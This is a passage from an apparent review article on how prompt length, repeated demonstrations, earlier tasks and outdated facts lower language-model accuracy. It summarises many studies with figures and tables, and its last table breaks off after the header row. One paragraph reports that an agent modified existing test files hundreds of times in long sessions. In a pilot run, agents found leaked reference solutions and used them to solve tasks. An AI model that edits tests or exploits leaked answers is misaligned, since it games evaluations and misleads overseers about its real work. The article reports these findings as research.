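The loss in Repeat depends on the number of copies. When Xu and colleagues varied that number, accuracy first rose, then fell after more than eight repetitions. This pattern was clearer with two demonstrations per class. Matching the length of a 16-task stream takes about 16 copies of an average block, which is past the peak. With fewer copies, the same test would have shown higher accuracy with a longer prompt.

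A plausible cause of the rise is that the model can't use later demonstrations when it processes the first one, but can use all of them when it processes the second copy. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning*, using Meta's original LLaMA models on six classification tasks. They replaced the labels with unrelated words, so the models had to learn what each label meant from the prompt.

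Copying the demonstrations did little by itself. With four demonstrations, the average accuracy of the model with 65 billion weights rose from 59.8% to 60.2%. It reached 65.0% when Gong and colleagues also restricted attention so that each demonstration could attend to every other one only once. Their explanation is that when a demonstration appears a second time, the model can repeat the label from the first time without using the relation between inputs and labels. This shortcut doesn't help with the test input, which has no earlier copy.

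They also added more demonstrations on SST-2, a task of sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Accuracy levelled off at about 16 demonstrations. With plain copying, it then dropped by 12.0 points between 24 and 30 demonstrations and by another 25.2 between 30 and 40. With restricted attention, accuracy did not collapse, although the prompt held the same text. So the copies did harm only when the model could attend to both, though the restriction also roughly halved the text each token could attend to.

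Another possible reason for the collapse is that the prompts were too long for the model. The original LLaMA models had a context window of 2,048 tokens. Copying all but one of 30 demonstrations gives 59 in total, and doing the same with 40 gives 79. If a review with its template takes about 35 tokens, 59 of them already fill the window. In that case, the drop would tell us little about prompts that fit.

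Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline they saw. Repetition can make a language model's output degenerate, and shuffling the demonstrations within each copy generally gave better results than keeping the same order in every copy. The model may also overfit to the few examples it sees, much as it would if finetuned on them for too many rounds. Neither explanation involves length itself, so a decline in Repeat isn't clear evidence that longer prompts reduce accuracy.

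Duplicates seem to matter less when they are reference material. Coding agents often read the same file several times, and each reading adds another copy to the history. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) instead kept a single, current copy of each file in the prompt. Across four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, final prompts became 15% to 32% shorter, while the share of tasks solved stayed about the same. The change also removed outdated versions of files, so it reduced distraction as well as length. However, a cut of at most a third might be too small to show an effect.

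### Padding a good demonstration

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* comes closer to isolating the effect of length with worked examples. Its padding test uses MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers had a model write a reworded version that the same reasoning solves, and they checked the answers by majority vote. They dropped pairs that were nearly identical or had the same final answer, leaving 318 pairs. The reworded problem and its solution then served as an unusually good demonstration for the original.

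A single good demonstration gave higher accuracy than no demonstrations or unrelated ones. The researchers then lengthened the prompt, either by repeating the good demonstration or by adding demonstrations of unrelated problems. In both cases, accuracy rose at first, but as the prompt kept growing, it fell below that of all three original prompts.

The paper concludes that length alone is enough to cause the loss, since repeating a good demonstration adds nothing of lower quality. But this design, like Repeat, adds length and repetition together, so it can't separate their effects. It also may not rule out distraction, because every copy shows a problem very similar to the test problem but with a different answer, and a model that confuses the two will answer wrongly.

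A related experiment in the same study shows that such mix-ups are common. It gave the model Ministral-3-8B solved problems from MATH500 as demonstrations. Some were random. Others were similar to the test problem and came from those that the model had solved on some attempts and failed on others. The second group was harder and had much longer solutions.

| Demonstrations | Average prompt tokens | Accuracy | Answers that matched a demonstration's problem |
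|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 87.5% | – |
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| 3 retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

Replacing three random demonstrations with three retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. With the retrieved demonstrations, the model answered one of the demonstrations instead of the test problem 64.3% of the time. It made other mistakes about 9% of the time, which is less than its 12.5% error rate with no demonstrations. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from solving the wrong problem, which is a form of distraction.

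Length still seems to affect how often this happens. One long demonstration led to the same accuracy and the same share of mix-ups as three shorter ones with almost the same total number of tokens. If the number of competing problems mattered instead, the single demonstration should have lowered accuracy less and caused fewer mix-ups. The comparison is imperfect, since the single demonstration was also the one most similar to the test problem.

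The effect depends on the model. Three random demonstrations lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 83.2% to 79.8%, and they raised Gemma 4 E4B's from 67.7% to 77.9%. Three retrieved demonstrations also raised Gemma 4's accuracy, to 74.1%. Gemma 4 often failed to put its final answer in the required format, so the demonstrations probably helped by showing that format.

### Length without demonstrations

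Studies of question answering can control length better, because the added text doesn't have to teach anything. For *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions whose answers depend on two facts. For example, one paragraph might state that Ann is younger than Ben, another that Cara is younger than Ann, and the question might be whether Cara is younger than Ben. They embedded the two paragraphs in texts of 250 to 3,000 tokens. As the texts got longer, average accuracy over five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%.

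Levy and colleagues varied the padding and the position of the facts separately. Accuracy fell even when the padding consisted only of copies of the two relevant paragraphs, which left no irrelevant text to search through or ignore. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with this padding than with irrelevant text. When the two paragraphs were adjacent, accuracy was often highest if they came last, next to the question, which suggests recency bias. When unrelated text separated them, the loss was very large.

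These tests show that distance and irrelevant text each add to the loss. As with Repeat, the copies can't separate the effect of length from that of repetition. Unexpectedly, passages from books, which have nothing to do with the question, lowered accuracy more in most models than paragraphs from the same kind of puzzle. But the researchers left out every paragraph that mentioned the people in the question, so the similar text never competed with the right facts. The blocks of a task stream do compete, at least where two tasks have similar inputs but different labels.

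In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail on long inputs because they can't find the relevant passage. They put a problem at the start of the prompt, unrelated essays after it, and the question at the end. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as in short prompts, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

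They then removed possible causes one at a time:

- Blank space instead of essays leaves length and distance but almost nothing to distract the model. Accuracy still fell.
- Masking prevents the model from attending to the padding at all, so it sees the same words as in the short prompt, only farther apart. Accuracy fell by a similar amount.
- Placing the problem directly before the question removes the distance and keeps the length. The drop was again similar.

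Masking is the cleanest test of distance among these designs, because masked padding cannot distract the model or take attention away from the problem. Placing the problem beside the question separates the effect of length from that of distance, but not from that of distraction if the padding contains text. Together, the results show that a model can lose accuracy when there is no distracting text, and also when there is no distance between the problem and the question.

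However, a model that passes the reciting test by copying a passage doesn't necessarily use that passage when solving the problem. In one example, a model working past 25,000 blank tokens wrote that x₂ equals 100 but then failed to use this value, saying it couldn't compute x₃ because it didn't have the value of x₂.

The larger commercial models were mostly less affected. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy didn't change on adding variables, fell by 1% on the multiple-choice questions and fell by 7% on school mathematics. Gemini's accuracy on school mathematics rose by 6%. Claude 3.5 lost more than half its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions but far less on the other tasks. Claude's results may be unreliable, because the paper lists the same four numbers for it on adding variables and on writing code, which looks like a copying error.

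In *Context Rot*, Chroma's report on 18 models, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) also tried to isolate length by keeping the tasks simple. In one task, the model only has to reproduce a series of repeated words. Performance got worse as the input grew, though unevenly. The task requires no learning or reasoning, but a longer input also requires a longer answer, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The task therefore can't separate the effects of input length and output length.

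In these studies, a longer prompt is not always worse. Llama-3.1-8B lost a quarter of its accuracy on exam questions when the prompt was padded with useless text, but it gained 13 points in the HELMET classification tests, where the added text consisted of demonstrations. The information in those demonstrations outweighed any harm from the extra length. A task stream lies between these two cases because only a small part of the added text concerns the task being tested.

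Newer models that reason before answering can also lose accuracy because they reason less when the prompt contains other material. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested models on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics questions, with and without added context. Accuracy fell by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview when the context was added, and the models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems. Shorter reasoning can't explain the losses in Task Haystack, where a model outputs a label as its next token without reasoning first.

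## Do earlier tasks lower accuracy on a different, later task?

Earlier tasks can lower accuracy on a later one, but how often they do depends on the comparison. In short conversations, a history from another task lowered scores about as often as it raised them compared with no history, and nearly always lowered them compared with a history from the task being tested.

Task streams cannot cleanly show whether earlier tasks lower accuracy on a later one, because the tested task can appear anywhere in the stream and its own demonstrations are always in the prompt. Other experiments use a simpler prompt, with one task followed by a question from another. Any drop in accuracy on that question is then proactive interference, meaning interference from the earlier task.

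### Six turns of another task

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave four chat models six turns of one task and then a question from another. Each turn held a question and its correct answer, with no demonstrations of the final task. The five tasks were summarising news, answering questions about tweets, judging whether film reviews are positive, and answering multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and on human ageing. Turns in the four tasks they measured averaged 75 to 143 tokens, so six turns came to under 1,000 tokens, and any harm at that size has little to do with prompt length.

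Each change is relative to the model's zero-shot score, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as −20%. The table includes histories from the same task for comparison.

| History | Final question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Algebra | −10.4 ± 11.3 | −7.6 ± 4.5 | −19.3 ± 1.2 | −22.6 ± 7.3 |
| Tweet questions | Algebra | −14.1 ± 11.9 | −7.6 ± 2.7 | −12.3 ± 4.4 | −8.5 ± 6.0 |
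| Film reviews | Algebra | +1.8 ± 3.8 | −9.2 ± 3.1 | −13.1 ± 4.6 | +12.2 ± 5.6 |
| Algebra | Algebra | +16.2 ± 5.5 | +0.3 ± 3.1 | −1.4 ± 14.9 | +32.9 ± 12.1 |
| News summaries | Film reviews | +0.1 ± 1.6 | −1.0 ± 2.4 | +1.8 ± 0.2 | −0.8 ± 0.6 |
| Tweet questions | Film reviews | −0.3 ± 3.4 | −1.0 ± 1.5 | +2.7 ± 0.5 | −1.2 ± 0.2 |
| Algebra | Film reviews | −0.2 ± 1.3 | +0.8 ± 0.7 | −5.3 ± 0.2 | +1.3 ± 0.2 |
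| Film reviews | Film reviews | +3.0 ± 1.4 | +1.7 ± 1.1 | +2.5 ± 0.6 | +3.2 ± 0.5 |

The algebra test had only 99 questions, so losses that look large as percentages amount to only a few questions. Without any history, Mistral-7B answered 21 correctly (21.2%), which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its 22.6% relative loss after news summaries is about five questions. GPT-4 started at 58.6%, and its losses of 7.6% are also four or five questions. The error ranges seem to reflect repeated runs with different histories. If so, they leave out the uncertainty from testing on so few questions.

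The film reviews give firmer evidence because there are about 1,070 of them. Eleven of the twelve switches to the review task changed accuracy by less than 3%. The exception was Llama 2 switching from algebra, where accuracy fell by 5.3%, or about 50 reviews, which is too many to explain by chance.

The models answered in free text, and a program then looked for the chosen option. Some of the answers counted as wrong were ones the program could not read. GPT-3.5 gave no readable answer to seven algebra questions even with no earlier task in the conversation. Gupta and colleagues found that after a task switch, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B were prone to such failures on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 on film reviews.

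In their paper's full results, the score rose after a switch in 29 of the 58 combinations of model, history and final task, although the paper describes improvements as rare and marginal. The score fell in 27 combinations and stayed the same in two. Each result is a single figure without an error range. GPT-3.5 did worse in 11 of its 15 combinations, while GPT-4 did better in nine of 14. Not all the gains were small, as GPT-4's score on tweet questions rose by 25.6% after film reviews. That score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so the history may only have made the answers shorter and closer to the reference in style.

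### A measure that needs no correct answers

A company that runs a chatbot does not know the right answer to each user's question, so it can't measure a loss of accuracy directly. Gupta and colleagues propose measuring how much less likely the history makes the answer that the model would have given without it:

τ = E[ log( P(r\* | u) ÷ P(r\* | u, h) ) ]

Here u is the final question, h is the history, r\* is the model's zero-shot answer, and E is the average over questions and histories. If the model gives r\* a probability of 0.8 without the history and 0.1 with it, the ratio is 8 and its logarithm is 2.1. A value of zero means the history makes no difference, and a negative value means the history makes the model more confident in its original answer. τ could be calculated only for the two open models, because the necessary probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

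On algebra, τ agreed well with Mistral-7B's accuracy. It was highest, at 3.1, after the news summaries, which lowered accuracy the most, and lowest after the film reviews and algebra questions, which raised it. τ did not agree with Llama 2's accuracy. The news summaries lowered that model's accuracy the most but had the lowest τ of the four histories, at 5.2. A history of other algebra questions barely changed its accuracy but had a τ of 31.5, which corresponds to a ratio of nearly 50 trillion.

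The ratio can be this large because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the history leads the model to phrase its answers differently, every token of a long zero-shot answer can become less likely, even when the model chooses the same option with and without the history. A high τ therefore indicates that the history changed the reply, but the reply may still be correct.

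### What predicts the damage

Gupta and colleagues tested two possible predictors, the length of the text in the history and the similarity between the tasks. They found no correlation with length. Both open models did better on algebra after tasks with longer turns, but this pattern did not appear on film reviews, and four history tasks are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Four chatbots ranked the tasks by similarity to the final task, but the ranking was only weakly related to the loss in accuracy. The chatbots agreed that film reviews were the task least like algebra, yet switching from film reviews to algebra was the only switch that improved Mistral-7B's accuracy on algebra.

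They also replaced the history with random conversations that the models had generated. Accuracy on film reviews did not change, but accuracy on algebra did, most of all for Llama 2. They conclude that the change of task, rather than the presence of unrelated text, causes most of the harm. The algebra result fits that conclusion poorly, because a history with no particular task also changed the score.

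### Two baselines, two answers

Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, compare a history from another task with a history of the same length from the right task:

switch cost = 100 × (score after another task − score after the same task) ÷ score after the same task

Their reason is that a conversation with any history differs from one with none in several ways, including its length and its effect on the format of the answer. Giving both prompts a history holds some of these differences constant, but it also introduces a new one, because a history from the task being tested consists of demonstrations. The switch cost is therefore the harm from the other task plus the benefit that the missing demonstrations would have brought.

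Results from Gupta and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters, because they tested every model after both same-task and different-task histories. Dividing a model's score after a different task by its score after the same task, then subtracting 1, gives the switch cost. Llama 2's summarising score rose by 11.8% after algebra questions and by 158.8% after other news summaries, so its switch cost is 1.118 ÷ 2.588 − 1, or −56.8%.

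| Model | History | Final question | Against no history | Against a same-task history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Algebra | News summaries | +11.8% | −56.8% |
| GPT-4 | Film reviews | Tweet questions | +25.6% | −7.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews | Algebra | +18.2% | −8.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Tweet questions | Ageing questions | −12.8% | −27.6% |

Of the 58 switches in the grid, 27 are losses on the first measure and 56 on the second, although both counts are based on the same answers from the same models.

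The comparison with no history is useful to someone deciding whether to open a new conversation before changing the subject. The same-task comparison shows how much accuracy is lost by leaving other material in the prompt when it could be filled with demonstrations of the right task. It is also closer to Task Haystack's single-task accuracy, although Task Haystack's streams still contain the right demonstrations and these short conversations do not.

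### Changing between text and pictures

Kawarada and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini and three open models on six tasks. Three use only text: film reviews, tweet questions and multiple-choice mathematics. Three use pictures: writing captions, answering simple questions about a picture, and answering ones that also require outside knowledge. The history held one, three or five turns with correct answers, and they repeated each test with five random samples of history.

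They sorted the switches by whether the history and the final question differed in modality (text or pictures), in the need for reasoning, or in answer format. A difference in modality lowered accuracy the most on average. At five turns, it added between 3.6 and 11.7 percentage points to the accuracy loss, depending on the model. A difference in answer format added 6.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini but had no significant effect on the other three models at that length. A difference in the need for reasoning did not measurably lower accuracy.

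The average for modality hides a large difference between the two directions. These are the switch costs after five turns:

| Model | Text, then a picture question | Pictures, then a text question | Switch within one modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −35.5% | −4.5% | −14.0% |
| Gemma-3n | −42.7% | −7.8% | −21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | −29.0% | −0.8% | −3.2% |
| Pixtral | −19.0% | −3.2% | −4.4% |

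Kawarada and colleagues suggest that a text history overwhelms a model's processing of the picture and leaves it working with text alone. But in all four models, switching from pictures to text lowered accuracy less than an average switch within one modality. So a change of modality can't be harmful in itself, and the loss of accuracy when switching from text to pictures must depend on something about the picture tasks.

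One possible explanation for the loss is the form of the answers. The simple picture questions expect an answer of a word or two, and the scoring compares it with answers that people gave. GPT-4.1-mini's answers averaged 1.69 words after a history of other picture questions and 3.69 words after multiple-choice mathematics. In one case it replied "Yes, the leaves are large" where "yes" was expected. The largest loss charted for GPT-4.1-mini, 62.6% at three turns, came from this switch from mathematics to simple picture questions, while the loss from the reverse switch was 4.8%.

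Demonstrations of the picture task show the model how short the answer should be, so removing them lowers accuracy a lot, whatever replaces them. Multiple-choice questions probably depend less on demonstrations, because the instruction can specify the format. The asymmetry may therefore come largely from how much same-task demonstrations help in the baseline, rather than from interference by the earlier task. Scores without any history would distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark compares only one history with another.

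### Changing the rule in the middle of a prompt

In both conversation studies, the final question came without demonstrations of its own. Rød and colleagues studied what happens when the new task does have them. They trained small transformers, the type of model that underlies language models, to predict a number y from two numbers x₁ and x₂. Each example in the prompt was an input with its output, and the outputs followed one of two kinds of rule:

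linear: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

quadratic: y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²) ÷ √3

The model has to infer the weights w₁ and w₂ from the examples. In the main test, a prompt began with 0 to 20 linear examples, continued with 0 to 20 examples of a quadratic rule with new weights, and ended with a quadratic input. For each combination of example counts, the researchers ran 1,000 trials with new rules and averaged the squared error of the prediction.

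Inputs and weights come from a standard normal distribution, and dividing by √3 gives both kinds of output a variance of 2. A model that ignored the prompt and always answered zero would therefore have an average squared error of 2. A model that kept applying the old linear rule would have an error of 4, twice that, because its predictions would vary as much as the true answers and be unrelated to them.

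With no linear examples and more than two quadratic ones, the error was almost zero, which is possible because two examples are enough to determine two weights. Adding linear examples at the start raised the error, and adding quadratic examples after them lowered it again. No fixed number of quadratic examples restored accuracy. Longer runs of linear examples took more quadratic ones to overcome, and each additional quadratic example helped less than the last. When few quadratic examples followed, the first few linear ones caused most of the increase in error.

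The one exception was in the model that recovered best. When it had very few quadratic examples, a few linear ones reduced its error. Rød and colleagues think the linear examples pushed the model towards smaller quadratic weights, which are a safer guess when there is little evidence. The benefit disappeared once the model had enough quadratic examples.

The speed of recovery also depended on the order of training. In sequential training, the model saw only linear rules in the first half and only quadratic rules in the second. Mixed training began with linear rules and then drew on both kinds at random, while random training drew on both throughout. Sequentially trained models recovered fastest and randomly trained ones slowest. After a long run of linear examples, the randomly trained models improved only slightly as they saw more quadratic ones.

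The sequential models' lead and quick recovery may come from having specialised in quadratic rules, not from any skill at switching. They did much worse when quadratic examples came first and the final question was linear, which Rød and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting during training. A model that has partly lost the ability to handle linear rules is hard to mislead with linear examples. The mixed and random models had similar errors in both directions.

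Every training prompt followed a single rule, so treating all the examples as evidence for one rule was the right strategy in training, but it lowered accuracy in the test. The test prompts also had no instruction marking the change of rule, whereas a chat user normally states the new request. The experiment shows that interference can arise from examples alone. Because of these conditions, the small models and the two-dimensional inputs, it does not estimate how large the effect is in a commercial model.

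### What carries over

Earlier tasks tend to help when something in them also applies to the later one. *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks* (2024) uses this for new tasks that have no labelled data. The demonstration is a labelled example from a different task, chosen because its input is similar in meaning to the new input. Using more than one such example did not improve performance and often lowered it.

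Software agents carry over knowledge of a project as well as a format. Because of this, agents in the long sessions that Froger and colleagues tested inspected 24% to 32% fewer files on coding tasks than in fresh sessions. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did this with almost no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek v4 Pro reduced its effort further, made broad edits early, and modified existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

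On the simulated smartphone, agents wrote small programs and reused them in later tasks, along with any mistakes they contained. One program fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, even if there were more. Runs using programs with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using programs that checked whether they had every record. The comparison is observational, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

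Knowledge carried over from earlier tasks can also inflate a score. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a faulty set-up left the reference solutions in a hidden part of the project's history. Agents found them during the early tasks and solved every task from the third on. The exploit never appeared in fresh sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had found.

An earlier problem can lower accuracy even when it is of the same kind as the later one. *Reasoning Shift* also tested five reasoning models on a problem that followed one unrelated problem from the same benchmark, and accuracy fell in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. The drops ranged from 0.3 points, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on olympiad mathematics, to 8.4 points, for Kimi K2 Thinking on graduate-level science questions. On the science questions, Gemini's reasoning shrank from about 12,900 tokens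 to 3,300 but its accuracy fell only 0.9 points, so shorter reasoning does not always lower accuracy by much.

For such models, the same-task history that Kawarada and colleagues use as a baseline may lower accuracy. Switching tasks could then look harmless, or even helpful, although the model would have done better in a new conversation.

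## Are earlier tasks forgotten as later ones arrive?

Models lose accuracy on earlier material as later material accumulates, sometimes within a few hundred tokens. But when a later fact replaces an earlier one, the more common error is to answer with the outdated fact.

To separate these effects, researchers fix the order of the material, which Task Haystack randomises. They put some material first, add more after it, and then ask about the beginning or the end.

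### Stories that accumulate

Coleman, Hurtado and Lomonaco (2023), in *In-context Interference in Chat-based Large Language Models*, tested Vicuna-13B, an open chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA. They used bAbI, a set of simple stories in which people walk from room to room, with questions such as "Where is Kyle?" The model answered only 58% of the questions on the full stories correctly, so the researchers cut each story to its last two sentences, gave every character a unique name, and selected 50 stories that the model could handle. With one such story in the prompt, its accuracy was 100%. They then added stories to the conversation one at a time, each time asking about every story so far. With eight stories, accuracy was about 75%.

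Prompt length can't explain much of this loss, since eight short stories come to only about 150 tokens, plus the questions and answers. The stories also didn't contradict one another, because no two shared a character. But the starting score was 100% partly because the stories were selected from those the model got right. The model also chose its words partly at random, so it might have missed some questions if asked again, even with nothing added. Its earlier answers stayed in the conversation, and it was instructed to keep its answers consistent, so one mistake could lead to several.

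Coleman and colleagues tried two remedies. Accuracy kept falling when they summarised the earlier stories, but it held steady as the number of stories grew when they kept only six and deleted older ones. They point out that deletion also removes the model's chance to change an old answer, so the steady score does not mean that the model remembered the deleted stories. The study covers one model with a limit of 2,048 tokens and is now mainly useful as an early demonstration.

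*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) compared how two kinds of later text affect recall of a list of ten facts. One was repetitions of the nursery rhyme *Humpty Dumpty*, which add length but almost no information, and the other was text with new information. The new information lowered recall much more.

Later instructions can weaken earlier ones in the same way. *RefuteBench 2.0* (2025) measured how well models followed a user's first correction, before and after the user made two more. Every model did significantly worse afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially scored 4.83 on translation, but its scores for translation, summarising and writing then fell considerably. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, still scored between 4.2 and 4.5 on all three after the extra corrections.

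A model's own writing can also make it forget earlier material. In *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, Li and Wang asked models to elaborate on one of several related items in the prompt. Recall of the other items fell by 11.2 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 24.9 points in Qwen2.5-72B. In the larger model, listing the items' names after the elaboration recovered 98% of the loss, but listing them before it recovered none. The forgotten items were therefore still accessible when the cue came afterward.

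### Practising a task once or several times

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, tested whether a model retains a rule inferred from examples, rather than whether it recalls facts. Their tasks were Markov chains, which are random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. For example, A might lead to B 70% of the time and to C 30% of the time. Each task had its own randomly generated chain with four or eight states, so the model could not know the probabilities from training and had to estimate them from a sequence of letters. A label such as "target task" or "interference task" marked each stretch of the prompt.

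They compared three schedules for the target chain:

- Single practice gives one block of 100 steps.
- Massed practice gives one block of 500 steps.
- Distributed practice gives five blocks of 100 steps, with steps from other chains in between.

After the practice, the prompt continued with up to 700 steps of another chain, followed by a test on the target. The score compares the model's predicted probabilities with the true ones. A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than treating all states as equally likely, and 1 means they match perfectly.

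With single and massed practice, scores fell sharply as soon as the other chain began and then declined a little further. With distributed practice they held up much better. These are the scores on eight-state chains with distributed practice, where the last row is a small network that learned the same sequences by updating its weights:

| Steps of the other chain before the test | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
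|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.753 | 0.783 | 0.792 |
| Mamba | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.608 | 0.724 | 0.726 |
| Small trained network | 0.577 | 0.540 | 0.491 | 0.464 | 0.448 |

Llama scored as well after 600 steps of interference as it did with none. Its score dipped slightly in between, but the error margins in most cells are between 0.05 and 0.1, so the dip is weak evidence of forgetting.

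Retention also depended on the spacing between practice blocks. Kang and colleagues separated the blocks by 10 to 600 steps, and average retention peaked at spacings between 100 and 400, or one to four times the length of a block. All four language models showed this peak, but the three networks trained on the sequences did not. The language models were Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-R1, Mamba and RWKV-7. The last two process text with a running internal state instead of ordinary attention. The paper's reference list gives different versions for two of the models, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model and RWKV-4, so it is unclear which versions produced the results.

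Kang and colleagues compare the peak to the spacing effect in human learning, in which people remember more when they spread out their practice. A simpler possible explanation is that a distributed prompt shows the model that the target label means a return to the earlier rule. The label comes back four times after an interruption, and the test requires the same return. After massed practice, the label returns for the first time in the test. The labels improved scores under every schedule but most under the distributed one, which fits this explanation. The study did not separate it from an effect of spacing.

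They also scored how closely each model's forgetting resembles a person's. For this they fitted ACT-R, a psychological model in which every practice step leaves a trace that fades with time:

w(t) = ln Σ (κ(t − tᵢ))⁻ᵈ

retention = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w(t) − γ) ÷ s))

Here tᵢ is the time of each practice step, d is the rate of decay, κ converts steps in a prompt into human time, γ is the threshold for recall, and s is the amount of noise. The score measures how far the fitted d, s and γ lie from typical human values, in units of their standard deviations:

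distance = ((d − 0.50) ÷ 0.05)² + ((s − 0.32) ÷ 0.08)² + ((γ + 0.50) ÷ 0.71)²

Mamba came closest to the human values, with a distance of 273, followed by RWKV-7 (288) and DeepSeek-R1 (302). The three trained networks had distances between 445 and 482, and Llama 3 had a distance of 500. Kang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and RWKV have particularly human-like retention.

Mamba's distance of 273 puts it more than 16 standard deviations from the human average, and the noise term alone contributes 252 of the 273. For Llama 3 and the three trained networks, the fitted noise was exactly 2.00, which suggests the fitting procedure hit an upper limit. The score ranks models that are all very unlike people. The advantage of distributed practice does not depend on this score.

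### When a new fact replaces an old one

In the stories and the Markov chains, the earlier material remained correct, but in many real prompts it becomes outdated. For example, a patient's blood pressure changes or a user picks a different delivery address, and the model should use only the latest value.

The models that Wang and Sun tested lost accuracy even though the latest value was easy to find. The longest streams had 18,400 updates, but the last update to a key came, on average, only about 46 updates before the end. The prompt also named the keys both before and after the stream.

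With few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the correct one. With more updates, the errors spread to much older values. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, while many of their other wrong answers were values from the first few updates. Accuracy declined gradually when Wang and Sun shuffled together the updates to different keys. When the updates came in a strict sequence, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then collapsed.

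One test kept the prompt length constant and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost 100% accurate when it reported two keys and below 5% when it reported 46, so the text alone did not make the task impossible. But reporting more keys also made the answer longer, and the amount of outdated text stayed the same, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of adding old values.

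*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner control by reassigning one variable repeatedly and using unrelated lines to keep the prompt length constant. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect without reassignments and got worse as reassignments replaced unrelated lines. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion weights tolerated more reassignments but still made errors when a 320-line prompt contained 64 old values. They made none on 320-line prompts without reassignments, so old values rather than length caused the failures on this task.

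Telling a model to ignore the old values helps little. When Wang and Sun inserted instructions to forget all previous updates to a key, accuracy at 100 updates rose by less than 10 points, and errors clustered on the values just before the instruction, as if it had marked them for retrieval. Inserting a fake exchange in the middle of the stream worked better. The exchange consisted of a question about the current values, an invented answer, and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates as it normally was at 30 to 45. The exchange makes the model discount everything before it, so it would not suit a prompt whose earlier tasks still matter.

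Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, tested the same ability in about 2,000 conversations. They use "in-context forgetting" to mean the skill of disregarding information that no longer applies while keeping what does. Models did well when all the information still applied but struggled when they had to disregard some of it. The models that remembered best in the first condition were not the best in the second. The effect of context length differed between scenarios.

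Guo and colleagues reran the part of this benchmark, ICF-Bench, in which a user's preferences change. Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list, but old preferences accounted for 82.1% of its errors when it wrote its own answer and 29.4% when it chose from a list. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide why a model fails.

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, and the newest models have since largely solved the simple version. When Guo and colleagues gave models a variable with 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even with some reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Complex histories remain hard. In logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels between slots or changed software releases, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered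 18 correctly and ran out of output space on nine others. Both got all 40 right when the prompt stated the current state. The logs are hard partly because they require calculation, since they never state which parcel is in a slot at the end.

Two other studies from October 2026 likewise found that combining updates is harder than finding them. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among options in a single pass. Jev found single records correctly in prompts of up to 20,000 tokens, but its accuracy was between 53% and 80% when a user's current state depended on 16 updates. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 were an earlier state of the same user. In *DSV-Mem* (2026), a test of agents' memory in professional work, accuracy generally declined as the number of relevant updates grew. Outdated values made up 27.1% of errors, and lost or merged updates made up another 30%.

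### First values outlast the latest ones

Chattaraj and Raj asked models for both earlier values and the latest one, with up to 300 values for each of 46 categories. Asking only for the latest value can't show whether earlier values are easier to recall than recent ones.

Averaged over 39 models, accuracy on the first value was 93.9% with three values per category and 96.0% with 50. It then fell to 72.9% with 100, 45.5% with 200 and 24.6% with 300, so models forget early material. But accuracy on the latest value fell further, from 94% to 3% over the same range. Every model did better on first values than on latest ones, whereas people usually show the opposite pattern.

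The summary score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the number of values, with a maximum of about 188:

| Model | First value | Latest value |
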